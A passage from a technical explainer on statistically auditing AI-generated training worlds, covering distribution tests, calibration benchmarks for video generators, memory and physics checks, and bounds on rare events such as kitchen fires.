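Suppose 0.5% of reference kitchens contain a fire and no generated kitchen does. With the same-type kernel and only the types "fire" and "no fire", MMD² is 2 × 0.005², or 0.00005, about 58 times smaller than for the pets. Even the best possible classifier would distinguish generated from reference kitchens with only 50.25% accuracy, and it would take about 250,000 held-back kitchens to detect that difference from chance with 80% power. But if the designer's table has a row for fires at 0.5%, a generator that matched it would have only a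 0.7% chance of producing no fires in 1,000 independent kitchens. Seeing none would be significant for a single test, though not after correction for 40 attributes.

The published evidence on dropped types is less consistent. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that the Fréchet distance for images is sensitive to them. In *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022), a Fréchet score changed little when the researchers removed a few classes of data, then rose sharply once they had removed many. In the audio tests above, the Fréchet test and every version of the MMD test mostly failed to detect thinning of the cluster whose loss moved the average least. Sensitivity probably depends on how far the loss moves the mean and covariance, and losing a rare type usually moves them little.

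Generated worlds can lose rare content and still look realistic. *Frechet Forcing* (2026) describes a video world model whose training included Fréchet distances. During long rollouts, scenes that were rare in its training data, such as snow, drifted towards more common content while still looking realistic. The developers attribute this to a check that measured the realism of single frames but not consistency over time.

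### Showing that two distributions are close enough

If a test finds no significant difference, the generator may match the target, or the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. Suppose an auditor had checked only 50 kitchens and found 3 with pets. Under the 10% target, the expected number is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.1, so the test would not reject the target even though only 6% of the kitchens had pets.

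Large samples cause the opposite problem, because a test can then detect differences too small to matter. If the true share were 9.8% instead of the intended 10%, the share in a million independent kitchens would on average be more than six standard deviations below the target, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is unlikely to harm a robot's performance. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, note that with enough data a test will in practice always reject exact equality.

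They recommend reversing the hypotheses. The designer chooses an *equivalence margin*, θ, the smallest difference that would matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the distance D is at least θ, and the auditor needs evidence to reject it:

null hypothesis: D ≥ θ; alternative: D < θ

For a single share, the auditor can run two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. This amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose the designer accepts anything from 8% to 12%:

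| Kitchens with a pet | Observed share | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 250 | 10.0% | 6.9% to 13.1% | Undecided |
| 103 of 1,000 | 10.3% | 8.7% to 11.9% | Close enough |
| 62 of 1,000 | 6.2% | 4.9% to 7.5% | Too few |

An exact match in 250 kitchens isn't enough, so a generator can't pass merely because the auditor examined too few worlds.

Liu and Gandy apply the margin to MMD to compare whole distributions. One version of their test uses a normal approximation and can find equivalence too often when the margin is small. The other estimates the sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, and finds equivalence only if the measured MMD is far enough below θ. This second version is safer but needs more data to establish equivalence.

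Choosing θ is harder for MMD than for pets, because nobody knows offhand whether an MMD of 0.05 would harm a robot's training. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest margin at which the test reaches a chosen power, but that margin reflects the sample size more than what the agent needs. A designer could instead take a copy of the reference sample, remove half of the narrow galley kitchens, and measure how much the MMD changes. If losing those kitchens would be unacceptable, the margin has to be smaller than that change. Losing a rare type of world, such as one with a fire, would still leave the MMD within almost any practical margin, so fires need their own row in a table.

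### When the worlds should differ from reality

A designer who wants more fires and clutter than real homes have may object that a generator that matched real kitchens exactly would be a bad one. The objection is right about the target, but a reference sample from real homes can still be useful after *reweighting*. The auditor gives each reference kitchen a weight:

weight = share the designer wants / share in the reference sample

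Suppose 60 of 500 real kitchens (12%) have cluttered counters and the designer wants 40%. Each cluttered kitchen gets a weight of 40/12, or about 3.3, and each of the others gets 60/88, or about 0.68. The auditor then uses weighted averages to compute MMD or the Fréchet distance. The 500 reweighted kitchens are only about as informative as 287 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

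Reweighting can also distinguish a generator that produces the wrong number of cluttered kitchens from one whose cluttered kitchens look wrong. To do this, the auditor sets the weights using the generator's own share of cluttered kitchens instead of the share the designer wants. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) gives such a test using a classifier. The test averages the classifier's accuracy on one sample with its weighted accuracy on the other. If cluttered kitchens look alike in both samples, and so do tidy ones, the average is ½ for any classifier, however many cluttered kitchens the generator produces.

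Reweighting the reference sample cannot add examples that it lacks. If the designer wants fires in 5% of kitchens and only one of the 500 real kitchens has a fire, that kitchen gets a weight of 25, and the audit compares every generated fire with that one example. If the sample has no fires, the designer has to add some, perhaps from hand-built scenes.

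## Do events in generated worlds happen as often as they should?

Suppose a robot slides a glass to the edge of a table and lets go, and that in real kitchens three in ten glasses left like that fall off. In a generated kitchen, the glass might never fall. Someone watching the videos one at a time would find nothing wrong, because real glasses often stay put. Pooled two-sample tests like those in the previous section can also miss the error, because too many falls in one scene can offset too few in another.

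To measure how often a glass falls in generated kitchens, the auditor has to start many rollouts from the same opening picture, repeat the same actions, change only the seed and count the outcomes. Each new seed makes a new world, so the test compares worlds that share an opening. The outcomes should vary because the picture doesn't show everything that determines whether the glass falls. The generator is *calibrated* if each outcome occurs as often as it does in the reference process, here real kitchens.

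Three groups of researchers ran versions of this test on video generators in 2026. No generator they tried got the odds right throughout.

### Scenes with known odds

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses nine scenes whose correct probabilities are known. Two show a Galton board, where a ball drops through ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins, most often the middle one. In the other seven, a ball rolls into a symmetric fork, a person turns left or right at a T-junction, a double pendulum swings, a die rolls, someone draws a card, a lottery machine ejects one of 20 balls, and a roulette ball settles on a colour. Six video models each generated 32 videos per scene from the same picture and text, using different seeds. A Gemini model then identified the outcome of each video.

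The researchers report two figures for each model and scene. *Scorability* is the share of the 32 videos with a readable outcome. *Total variation distance* compares the readable outcomes with the correct odds:

TV = ½ · Σ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|

where p̂ᵢ is the share of videos with outcome i and pᵢ is its correct probability. The result is the share of videos that would have to end differently for the proportions to be right. For example, a coin that lands heads in 70% of videos has a distance of ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

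Even a perfect model would not score exactly 0 in a small sample, and its expected score grows with the number of possible outcomes. Sadeghi and colleagues give a formula for this, which produces the second column below for 32 readable videos:

| Scene | Expected from a perfect model | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a fork | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Person at a T-junction | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
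| Die | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Lottery with 20 balls | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Veo 3.1 had the worst die result, with the same face in all 32 videos. It also sent the walker the same way every time. HappyHorse sent balls left and right equally often at the fork, but its lottery score of 0.95 is possible only if the same ball came out in all 25 readable videos. A model's good result in one scene is therefore poor evidence of how it will do in another.

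After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers found significant errors in 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene that had enough readable videos to test. The other 16 are inconclusive. With 32 videos, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a biased fork only if the ball goes the same way about 74% of the time.

The models mostly produced a few common outcomes, but they didn't always underproduce rare ones. A roulette ball should land on green in 2.7% of spins. Five of the six models exceeded that rate, including SeeDance-2.0, where the ball landed on green in 4 of 27 readable videos. HappyHorse never produced green in 31 readable videos, but a fair wheel would also miss green in 31 spins 43% of the time.

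One cause of the concentration is the same prompt-following setting that made an image generator's default output less varied. On the die scene, when the setting in Cosmos3-Super was lowered from 9 to 1, the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.17, a value small enough to be due to chance alone. But the share of readable videos also fell, from 100% to 66%, so a developer who wants fairer dice may have to accept more unreadable videos.

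### The right outcomes at the wrong rates

Few household events have calculable odds, so *PAWBENCH* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) scores its 50 scenes in two ways. In 25 scenes, such as coin tosses and spinners, the correct odds are known, and the score is again total variation distance. In the other 25, such as a bottle flip or a dog reaching for a toy, the researchers could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so the score is coverage, the share of listed outcomes that occur at least once.

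They made 50 videos per scene with each of eleven generators, and counted a scene only if at least 20 of the 50 had a readable outcome. Here are four of the eleven:

| Generator | Total variation distance (scenes counted) | Coverage (scenes counted) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 0.205 (20 of 25) | 55.2% (23 of 25) |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.301 (6 of 25) | 71.7% (18 of 25) |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.354 (22 of 25) | 41.8% (25 of 25) |
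| HappyHorse | 0.431 (23 of 25) | 47.1% (25 of 25) |

Of the eleven generators, Cosmos 3 Super had the lowest distance and LTX-2.3 had the highest coverage, although many of LTX-2.3's videos were unreadable. Their average distance was 0.312, compared with 0.083 when the researchers replaced the generated outcomes with random draws from the correct odds and kept the number of readable videos the same.

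They also doubled the number of videos per scene for four generators. Coverage kept rising for three of them, but the distances hardly changed. So extra rollouts can turn up outcomes a smaller sample missed, but they cannot correct how often the generator produces each one.

### Odds that respond to the wrong things

The odds of an event in a generated world should change when, and only when, the physical situation changes. Pu and colleagues tested this with pairs of scenes. In one pair, a hand releases a pencil that is either upright or leaning to the left. The upright pencil should fall left half the time, and the leaning one every time. With the generator Wan2.2, the upright pencil fell left in 16 of 49 readable videos (33%) and the leaning one in 27 of 46 (59%). The lean made a leftward fall more likely, but still far short of certain.

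In another comparison, the researchers added a sign to a Galton board, with text that suggested an outcome. A sign can't affect where the ball lands, but several generators shifted much of their probability in response. An agent trained in such worlds might learn to predict events from labels and pay too little attention to tilt.

### Attempts to repair the odds

Pu and colleagues tried to correct the generators in three ways. The first was to write the outcome into each prompt. When GPT-5.5 chose a plausible outcome for each video, the total variation distance rose for all four generators tested, because GPT-5.5 chose outcomes in the wrong proportions. When the researchers requested outcomes in the correct proportions, the distance fell for all four, from 0.242 to 0.108 in the best case. However, the generators produced the requested outcome in only 38% to 58% of videos. The method also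 requires knowing the correct odds in advance. Because it fixes the ending before the agent acts, it is unsuitable for worlds where the ending should depend on the agent.

The second method changed the random noise from which each video starts. The researchers linked the noise in groups of five so that the members of each group differed more from one another. Coverage rose for all three generators tested. For Cosmos 3 Super, it rose from 55.2% to 63.9%, while distance fell only from 0.205 to 0.194. Linking the noise spreads a batch of videos more evenly over what the generator can already produce, but it doesn't change the odds for any single video.

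Their third method was further training. They trained five copies of Wan2.2 on pencil videos, each with a different share of pencils falling left, and then gave all five copies the upright and the leaning pencil:

| Left falls in the training videos | Upright pencil fell left | Leaning pencil fell left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
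| *Correct result* | *50%* | *100%* |

Training clearly changed the odds, but in both scenes at once, and no copy got the odds right for both pencils. Balancing the outcomes in the training data is therefore not enough, because the model also has to learn which odds apply to which scenes.

*Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings* (2026) proposes training generators towards the correct odds of events in nearly every scene, using data with only one recorded future per scene. An auditor testing a generator on real footage also has just one recorded future for each scene.

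### A test that needs only one real outcome per scene

A dashcam clip shows what the car ahead did, but not whether it had a 5% or a 50% chance of braking. Without that probability, the auditor can't compute a total variation distance. In DriveOddsBench, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a method, adapted from weather forecasting, that pools many clips.

They gave each model up to two seconds of real driving video and had it generate 16 continuations. Software then measured the same quantity in each one, such as the gap to the car ahead after four seconds, and measured it in the real continuation too. The *rank* of the real gap, R, is the number of generated gaps smaller than it, from 0 to 16. If the model's odds are correct, every rank is equally likely, for the following reasons:

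1. The real gap and the 16 generated gaps are then 17 independent draws from one distribution.
2. Swapping the label "real" between them changes no probability, a property called *exchangeability*. Each of the 17 is therefore equally likely to occupy any given position when they are sorted by size.
3. Exactly one gap occupies each position, so those 17 equal probabilities add up to 1, and the real gap has that position with probability 1/17.

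This holds for every clip, however likely the car ahead was to brake, so ranks from very different clips can go into one histogram, which should be flat. The real gap should be smaller than all 16 generated gaps in 1/17 of cases and larger than all of them in another 1/17, so it should fall outside their range in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%.

The histogram's shape also helps diagnose an error. Too many real outcomes at both ends suggest the generated futures are too alike. Too many at one end suggest the generated futures are shifted in one direction, for example with cars that always end up too far ahead.

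The argument fails if the real video differs from the generated ones in any other way. Liu and colleagues therefore kept every generated video, broke ties at random, and passed the real video through each model's own compression and decompression before measuring it. In a simulated yes-or-no case where the model was exactly right, counting only strictly smaller values instead of breaking ties at random made the test reject the model every time.

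### Why a forecast that ignores the scene can pass

Suppose that in half of the clips the car ahead has its brake lights on and the gap always shrinks to 10 metres, while in the other half the gap is always 30 metres. A forecaster who never looks at the clip predicts 10 or 30 metres with equal probability every time. The real gap tends to rank low among the forecast samples in the braking clips and high in the others. Across all clips, however, the real gaps are also split equally between 10 and 30 metres, so the pooled rank histogram is flat and the useless forecast passes.

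To catch this, Liu and colleagues add the *continuous ranked probability score*, which measures the error on each clip:

score = average |X − Y| − ½ · average |X − X′|

Here Y is the real gap, and X and X′ are two different generated gaps. The first term penalises distance from the real gap. The second lowers the score when the generated gaps are spread out, so that a model gains nothing by understating uncertainty. In the example, the blind forecast is on average 10 metres from the real gap, and two of its draws are on average 10 metres apart, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5. A model that used the brake lights correctly would score 0. One that always predicted 20 metres would score 10, which is worse than the blind forecast.

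*Skill* is the share of the blind forecast's error that a model removes, or 1 − (model's score / blind forecast's score). A model that ignores the scene has zero or negative skill. Both measures are needed because a model can be informative about each clip and still give the wrong odds.

### What the driving models got wrong

The eleven driving and general video models continued 200 clips recorded in US cities. The real outcome fell outside all 16 generated outcomes in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and in 61% for the worst, DriveLaW-Video. Nine of the eleven models had positive skill. Orbis 2 removed 56% of the blind forecast's error, so it clearly used the clip, but its generated outcomes still varied too little.

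The size of the excess depends on how many futures the auditor generates. With two per clip, real outcomes fell outside the range of the generated ones 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as they should. With 16 per clip, they did so 2.4 to 5.2 times as often as they should. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a ratio that does not depend on this number. They divide the average distance between two generated outcomes by the average distance between a generated outcome and the real one. The ratio is 1 for a calibrated model, and it was between 0.36 and 0.79 for the eleven models.

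Some misses concerned ordinary motion rather than surprising events. For five models, the real distance the camera car travelled fell outside the range they generated in at least 70% of the clips with this measurement. Those models had the wrong speed within the first 0.8 seconds. Five models also had a significant shift in the gap to the car ahead, with two making it too large and three too small. A developer can't fix a wrong speed by making the futures more varied, so it helps to distinguish a shift from a lack of spread before trying a repair.

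Passing the rank test would have been weak evidence anyway, because opposite errors in different kinds of clip can cancel in the pooled histogram, and Liu and colleagues measured only five main quantities.

### Misread and missing outcomes

Both benchmarks with listed outcomes use Gemini models to identify the outcome in each video. Sadeghi and colleagues checked 162 videos by hand and agreed with the model on 93.8%. In Pu and colleagues' larger check, the model matched the majority of human judges on 81.3% of the 888 videos for which both gave a clear answer. When a scene has two equally likely outcomes, random misreadings would make a biased generator look fairer than it is. A judge that tends to report "heads" when a coin toss is unclear would add a bias to the results that the generator doesn't have.

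Unreadable videos are a more serious problem, because the distance is calculated only from the readable ones. No model in CaliBench produced more than three readable pendulum videos out of 32, partly because rods bent or grew extra arms. If balls that go left are more likely to melt, balls will go right more often in the readable videos than in the full set. Sadeghi and colleagues tested the possible effect of unreadable videos by assigning each one in the four worst-affected scenes the outcome that most favoured the model. All six models still had a larger overall error than chance would explain, but their ranking could change.

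The outcome of an event can also be clear even when the way it came about is impossible. Pu and colleagues count a spinner that stops on blue as "blue" even if it jumped there, and they record the jump separately. An agent in the generated world would experience both the jump and the result.

### Applying the tests to interactive worlds

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists chance and rare events among the field's open challenges. It distinguishes models that predict passively, models that predict the results of given actions, and models that respond continuously while someone acts. The three benchmarks above mostly concern passive prediction. Their prompts describe at most a simple action, such as releasing a ball, and nobody controls the video after it begins.

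The methods transfer to interactive generators such as Genie 3 better than the numerical results do. For a kitchen generator that accepts a starting picture, an auditor could film 200 real pushes of objects on tables and start 16 rollouts from the first frame of each film. The auditor would repeat the filmed push in each rollout, then rank the object's real resting place among the generated ones. The push should follow a script fixed in advance. If the person filmed were free to react, they might reach out to catch a falling glass, and repeating that movement in the rollouts would give the generator evidence that the glass was about to fall.

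In worlds that exist as code, an auditor can largely avoid unreliable judges and the difficulty of reading an object's state, such as the motion of a pendulum. But the auditor still has to find out how often an event, such as a glass falling, happens in the real world.

### What an agent would learn about risk

Suppose that leaving a glass at the table's edge saves a robot 10 seconds, and that sweeping up a broken one takes 60. If three in ten glasses left there fall in real kitchens, the robot spends an average of 18 seconds sweeping for each glass, more than the 10 it saves, so it should push the glass further in. If only one in ten falls in the generated kitchens, the average is 6 seconds and the robot learns to leave glasses at the edge. The total variation distance between the real and generated outcomes is 0.2, slightly better than the lowest average in PAWBench. Training for longer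 would not help, because the robot would only learn the wrong rate more precisely.

Sadeghi and colleagues warn of a similar danger in safety testing, where overly predictable rollouts can hide rare but serious outcomes. A model can also generate rare events too often. An agent trained on SeeDance-2.0's roulette wheel would expect green about five times too often, and a household robot trained in a world where glasses break too easily might learn never to carry them.

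A designer who wants extra dangerous moments can steer a model towards rare events. Putting more glasses near edges is safer than making each glass more likely to fall, because it exposes the robot to the risk more often without changing the risk it learns. If the designer does raise the chance of a fall, they need to know by how much, so that training can give those falls less weight.

An auditor can't check every event this way, so it makes sense to start with those that would change the agent's choices. For the glass, that means repeating the test at several distances from the edge, which should change the odds of a fall, and with several wall colours, which should not. Fifty readable rollouts per condition are usually enough to tell a fall rate of 10% from one of 30%, but far too few to tell 0.1% from 1%.

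## Do generated worlds obey physics and remember themselves while an agent acts?

Suppose a robot leaves a generated kitchen through a door, sees a hallway, walks back in and opens the same door again. If the door now leads to a bathroom, the label "kitchen next to a hallway" is no longer correct after the first few seconds. Similarly, a kitchen that looks enclosed in its first frame is not enclosed if the robot can walk through the walls.

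These failures also affect what an agent learns. A robot trained in many homes where the bathroom moves might learn not to rely on memory, because remembering the room's location doesn't help. An auditor therefore needs to know how long generated worlds keep their layout and rules, and which types of world fail soonest. The evidence below comes from video generators. Worlds written in code normally store their layout, though their rules can still be wrong.

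### Sending the agent away and back

A *revisit test* moves the agent along a path, brings it back and compares the views. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, do this with ten short paths, such as moving left for a second and then right for a second:

1. Start the generator from a picture or a recorded video.
2. Send the actions for the outward path, then the opposite actions.
3. Pair each outward frame with the return frame that should show the same view.
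4. Average the squared differences between the paired frames' pixels.

They also measure memory against 3D scenes they built in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. The generator receives part of a recording and a list of actions, and has to continue the video as the engine did.

The paper tests only two generators, Matrix-Game 2.0 and its own MIND-World. MIND-World's first-person revisit error fell from 0.0359 to 0.0309 when it could draw on earlier frames. Matrix-Game 2.0 had an error of 0.0306 without using earlier frames.

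Comparing pixels works only if the agent returns to where it started. In one test, Matrix-Game 2.0 did not move the agent left on command but did move it right, so the agent ended far from the starting point. The paired frames then showed different places, which raises the error even if the generator has preserved both places perfectly. Conversely, a generator that showed a still picture regardless of the commands would have an error of zero.

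Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, reduce this problem by comparing the shape of the scene. They find the moment when the agent actually turned back, and reconstruct one cloud of 3D points from the video before it and another from the video after it. Even two reconstructions of an unchanged room differ slightly, so the researchers also split the outward cloud into random halves and measure the average gap between them, σ. If δ is the average distance from the outward points to the nearest return points, then

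retention = min(1, σ/δ)

For example, if σ is 2 cm and δ is 4 cm, retention is 0.5. Swapping the two clouds gives a second score, which detects objects that appear only on the return. The final memory score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is high only if both are high.

### Running the same actions in a physics engine

A revisit test can't show whether a ball bounced correctly. *Matched simulation* checks this by running the same actions in a physics engine and in the generated world. The method in *WMEval* has four steps:

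1. Build a scene in the Unity game engine and write a sequence of actions for it.
2. Run the actions in Unity, which records positions, speeds and collisions.
3. Give the generator Unity's opening frame and the same actions, translated into the generator's own controls.
4. Estimate the same quantities from the generated video and compare them with Unity's records.

The researchers, some of whom work at Unity, built nine scenes and tested six generators. In one scene, a ball has to roll, hit something, topple it and set off a cascade. A vision-language model judged the whole chain intact in 3 of 15 rollouts from Project Genie, the public version of Genie 3, and in 13 of 15 from Unity. Accuracy on Project Genie's videos was 90% for questions about single stages, so most stages looked right individually even though the full sequence usually broke somewhere.

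In a billiards scene, the momentum and energy of the balls were wrong by an average of 26.8% in Project Genie and 23.3% in Matrix-Game 2.0. The same measurement gave an error of 4.9% on Unity's own video, so measurement error explains only a small part of those figures.

Someone has to build a Unity copy of every scene, so this method can't check a thousand kitchens generated from different prompts. A generated ball may also roll differently from Unity's and still be plausible, because its weight can't be seen in the opening picture. In such cases, as with the falling glass, counting outcomes over many seeds is a fairer test.

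### Roaming for up to a minute

*WorldRoamBench* has 1,006 test cases, which last 10 to 60 seconds and cover twelve generators. The 147 physics cases all last 60 seconds, and many send the agent straight at an obstacle. The most common test is for *clipping*, or passing through something solid. In first-person worlds, software reconstructs the camera's path and checks whether the obstacle changed it. In third-person worlds, a vision-language model finds the moment of contact and examines it in close-up.

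Genie 3 scored 61.5 out of 100 on the first-person mechanics tests, which are mostly pass or fail. Happy Oyster, a commercial generator from Alibaba, where many of the researchers work, scored 45.5. None of the ten open generators scored above 7.4. The scores exclude rollouts in which the camera barely responded to the command. The tests probably also produce more wall collisions per minute than an agent wandering freely would.

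Xu and colleagues also noticed that Genie 3 was less likely to let the camera pass through walls when the first-person view included a held object, such as a cup. Stating in the prompt that the viewer was human did not fully remove this difference. An audit of household worlds should therefore test views with a visible robot arm separately from views without one.

Loss of control is another kind of failure. In third-person worlds, a rollout counted as controllable if the tracked character did not vanish or jump to another place. Happy Oyster passed in 96% of cases and Genie 3 in 84%, while the three open generators tested passed in 36% to 54%.

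### Asking people to compare whole systems

People can compare two generators without any reconstruction. *Hy-Nomas* (Tencent Hy Visual Generation Team, 2026) used groups of three trained annotators to compare the team's own generator, also called Hy-Nomas, with Genie 3 and two others. The team's benchmark, Hy-Nomas-Bench, has 280 cases, of which 60 test memory. Each memory case has a distinctive object, such as a red toolbox on a workbench, and four trips away and back.

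Hy-Nomas won 13.3% of the memory comparisons against Genie 3, tied 56.7% and lost 30.0%. With one verdict per case, that is 8 wins, 34 ties and 18 losses. If the two systems were equally good, the 26 untied cases would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so the evidence for Genie 3's lead is moderate. Tencent built Hy-Nomas, which also generated the first frames for the rival systems that needed one. Any resulting bias would more likely have favoured Hy-Nomas, which makes its loss more believable.

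An auditor can't convert these verdicts into a failure rate, because a tie may mean that both systems kept the toolbox or that both lost it. To measure the failure rate, the annotators would also have to judge each rollout on its own.

Human judges do have an advantage when a scene ought to change. In the Tencent team's example, someone who returns to a wall clock after ten minutes should find it in the same place but showing a later time, whereas a pixel comparison would give a higher score to a stopped clock.

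### Conflicting results

*WorldRoamBench* and *WMEval* both tested Genie 3, the latter under the name Project Genie, and both tested Matrix-Game 2.0. Their results point in different directions:

| Measure | Genie 3 | Matrix-Game 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| WorldRoamBench: first-person memory (higher is better) | 72.1 | 45.0 |
| WMEval: depth error in a garden after a full turn (lower is better) | 117.5% | 33.1% |
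| WorldRoamBench: first-person mechanics (higher is better) | 61.5 | 0.0 |
| WMEval: momentum and energy error in billiards (lower is better) | 26.8% | 23.3% |

The first two rows probably conflict because they use different references. The memory score compares a generated world with its own earlier frames, while the depth error compares it with Unity's garden. A generator that turned a small garden into a large one and then kept it large would have a good memory score but a high depth error. An auditor needs to compare a world with its own earlier frames to find out whether its label stays valid during play.

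The mechanics tests mostly check whether something solid stops the agent, while the billiards scene measures how fast the balls move. A generator can evidently be much better at one than the other, so a single "physics score" depends heavily on which events the test includes.

### Why scores from short clips do not carry over

Xu and colleagues report first-person memory scores for three ranges of duration:

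| Generator | Up to 15 s | 15 to 30 s | 30 to 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 73.0 | 59.8 | 29.9 |
| SANA-WM | 70.8 | 46.5 | 61.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |

HY-World 1.5 nearly matched Genie 3 in short rollouts but was far behind in long ones. Generators with good short-rollout scores tended to do better in long rollouts, but many changed rank, and Matrix-Game 3.0 fell from fourth to tenth. Across the twelve generators, the short-rollout score had almost no rank correlation (0.06) with the share of that score lost in long rollouts, so it did not predict how well memory would last. SANA-WM's dip and recovery is a reason to treat these results with caution. There were only 103 first-person memory cases in all, and differences between scenes or routes may explain part of the changes.

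Average scores for following commands fell much less, from 82.6 to 79.6. A world can therefore keep responding to the controls after it has lost its layout. All the physics cases last 60 seconds, so they do not show whether walls become less solid over time.

Memory may decline because each new frame depends on frames that the generator made earlier, which lets small errors grow. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) gives an approximate formula for generators that predict one discrete piece of data after another:

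error after T steps ≈ Lᵀ · initial error

Here L is the factor by which each step multiplies an existing error. If L were 1.01, with one step per frame at 24 frames per second, an error would grow 11-fold in 10 seconds and more than a million-fold in a minute. Real errors can't grow without limit, and the same survey describes another kind of generator in which errors grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Developers also train some generators on their own flawed output to teach them to correct it. Measuring a particular generator's error growth rate therefore requires long rollouts.

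The auditor should check several moments in each rollout, because comparing only the first and last frames could miss a dip in between. Picture quality in Happy Oyster and SANA-WM dipped after about 5 seconds and then partly recovered.

### Errors made by the judges

Automatic measurements can overstate a generator's performance. To decide which way the camera moved, Xu and colleagues try four thresholds for each video and keep the one that agrees best with the commands, which can only raise the measured accuracy. In their memory test, 20.2% of first-person cases reached the maximum score because any remaining difference was too small for the reconstruction to detect, as a knife disappearing from a worktop might be.

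Judges can also report failures that did not happen. In *WMEval*, the judge rejected 2 of 15 chains from Unity, all of which should have been intact. People's ratings in that study correlated well with the model's (0.90), but those ratings measured whether a scene matched its prompt, not whether a chain was intact.

An auditor can estimate both kinds of error by having people check some of the rollouts. Let a be the share of intact worlds that the judge wrongly fails, and m the share of failed worlds that it wrongly passes. Then

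true failure rate = (observed failure rate − a) / (1 − a − m)

For the chain of events, a is about 13%. If m is zero, Project Genie's observed failure rate of 80% becomes 77%, which hardly changes the conclusion. But a generator with an observed rate of 13% would have a corrected rate close to zero. Judge errors therefore matter most for types of world that seldom fail.

### Failure rates by world type and minute

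An average score can fail to describe any of the worlds it summarizes. *WMEval* scored how well motion in Project Genie followed the commanded direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two scenes scored 0.98 and 0.99, and a third, where the motion went largely the wrong way, scored −0.33, which gives an average of 0.55. Similarly, the three intact chains of events all came from one of the three ways of striking the target. That strike succeeded 3 times in 5, and the other two succeeded 0 times in 10.

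To turn such tests into a statement about the generator distribution, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Define failure in advance, for example as a door that leads to a different room, a robot that passes through a solid object, or a loss of control.
2. Generate 100 kitchens of each type, each from a different prompt, and make extra ones if a type is rare.
3. Run the same script in every kitchen, with wall contacts and return visits in each minute.
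4. Record the time of the first failure.
5. For each minute, divide the number of first failures by the number of kitchens still intact when that minute began.

Here is an invented result that uses the shares of island and galley kitchens from the earlier audit:

| Kitchen type | Share of all kitchens | Failed in minute 1 | Intact kitchens that failed in minute 2 | Failed within 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
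| With an island | 21% | 5 of 100 | 19 of 95 (20%) | 24% |
| Narrow galley | 4% | 30 of 100 | 42 of 70 (60%) | 72% |
| All others | 75% | 10 of 100 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 37% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 9.8% | 28.7% | 35.7% |

The total of 35.7% barely reflects galleys, which fail twice as often but contribute only 4% of the weight. With 100 galleys, the 95% interval for their two-minute rate is about 62% to 80%, narrow enough to distinguish them from the other types. The 5% rate for island kitchens in the first minute is less certain, because a judge that wrongly failed one intact kitchen in twenty would produce the same rate even if no kitchens had really failed.

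The overall two-minute failure rate also depends on the mix of kitchen types. It would rise to 41.7% if the designer changed the prompts to match the reference sample, in which 7% of kitchens had an island and 16% were galleys.

The failure rate per minute depends on the script as well as the generator, since a robot that touches walls twice as often may find twice as many faults. The auditor should therefore also report failures per wall contact and per return visit, which are easier to apply to an agent that behaves differently. A designer could use these figures to end training episodes in galley kitchens after one minute, when 70% of those kitchens are still intact, and episodes in island kitchens after two.

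## What does it show if a rare situation never appears in the sample?

The failure rates in the previous section came from counting failures. The invented audit found no fires in its 1,000 kitchens, so it can only give an upper limit on how often they occur.

### The 3/n limit

Suppose a situation occurs in a share p of worlds. One randomly drawn world lacks it with probability 1 − p, so n independent worlds all lack it with probability

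(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If none of 1,000 sampled kitchens contains a fire, the upper limit on the rate of fires is 0.3%. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would have no fires less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be anything from zero up to that limit. At 0.3%, 10 million training worlds would contain 30,000 fires.

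| True rate of fires | Chance that 1,000 kitchens contain none | Clean kitchens needed to bring the limit down to this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same figures of 299 and 2,995 and stresses that they assume the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of actual use. Three million one-minute rollouts at normal speed would take nearly six years in a single session, or about two days in 1,000 parallel sessions.

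If a situation never appears in the sample, that is strong evidence against a high rate but weak evidence against a low one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of evidence by how far a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose a designer considers two hypotheses equally likely: the generator never produces kitchen fires, or it produces a fire in one of every 100 kitchens. After 1,000 kitchens without a fire, the probability of the second hypothesis falls from 50% to 0.004%. If the second hypothesis is instead a fire in one of every 5,000 kitchens, its probability falls only to 45%.

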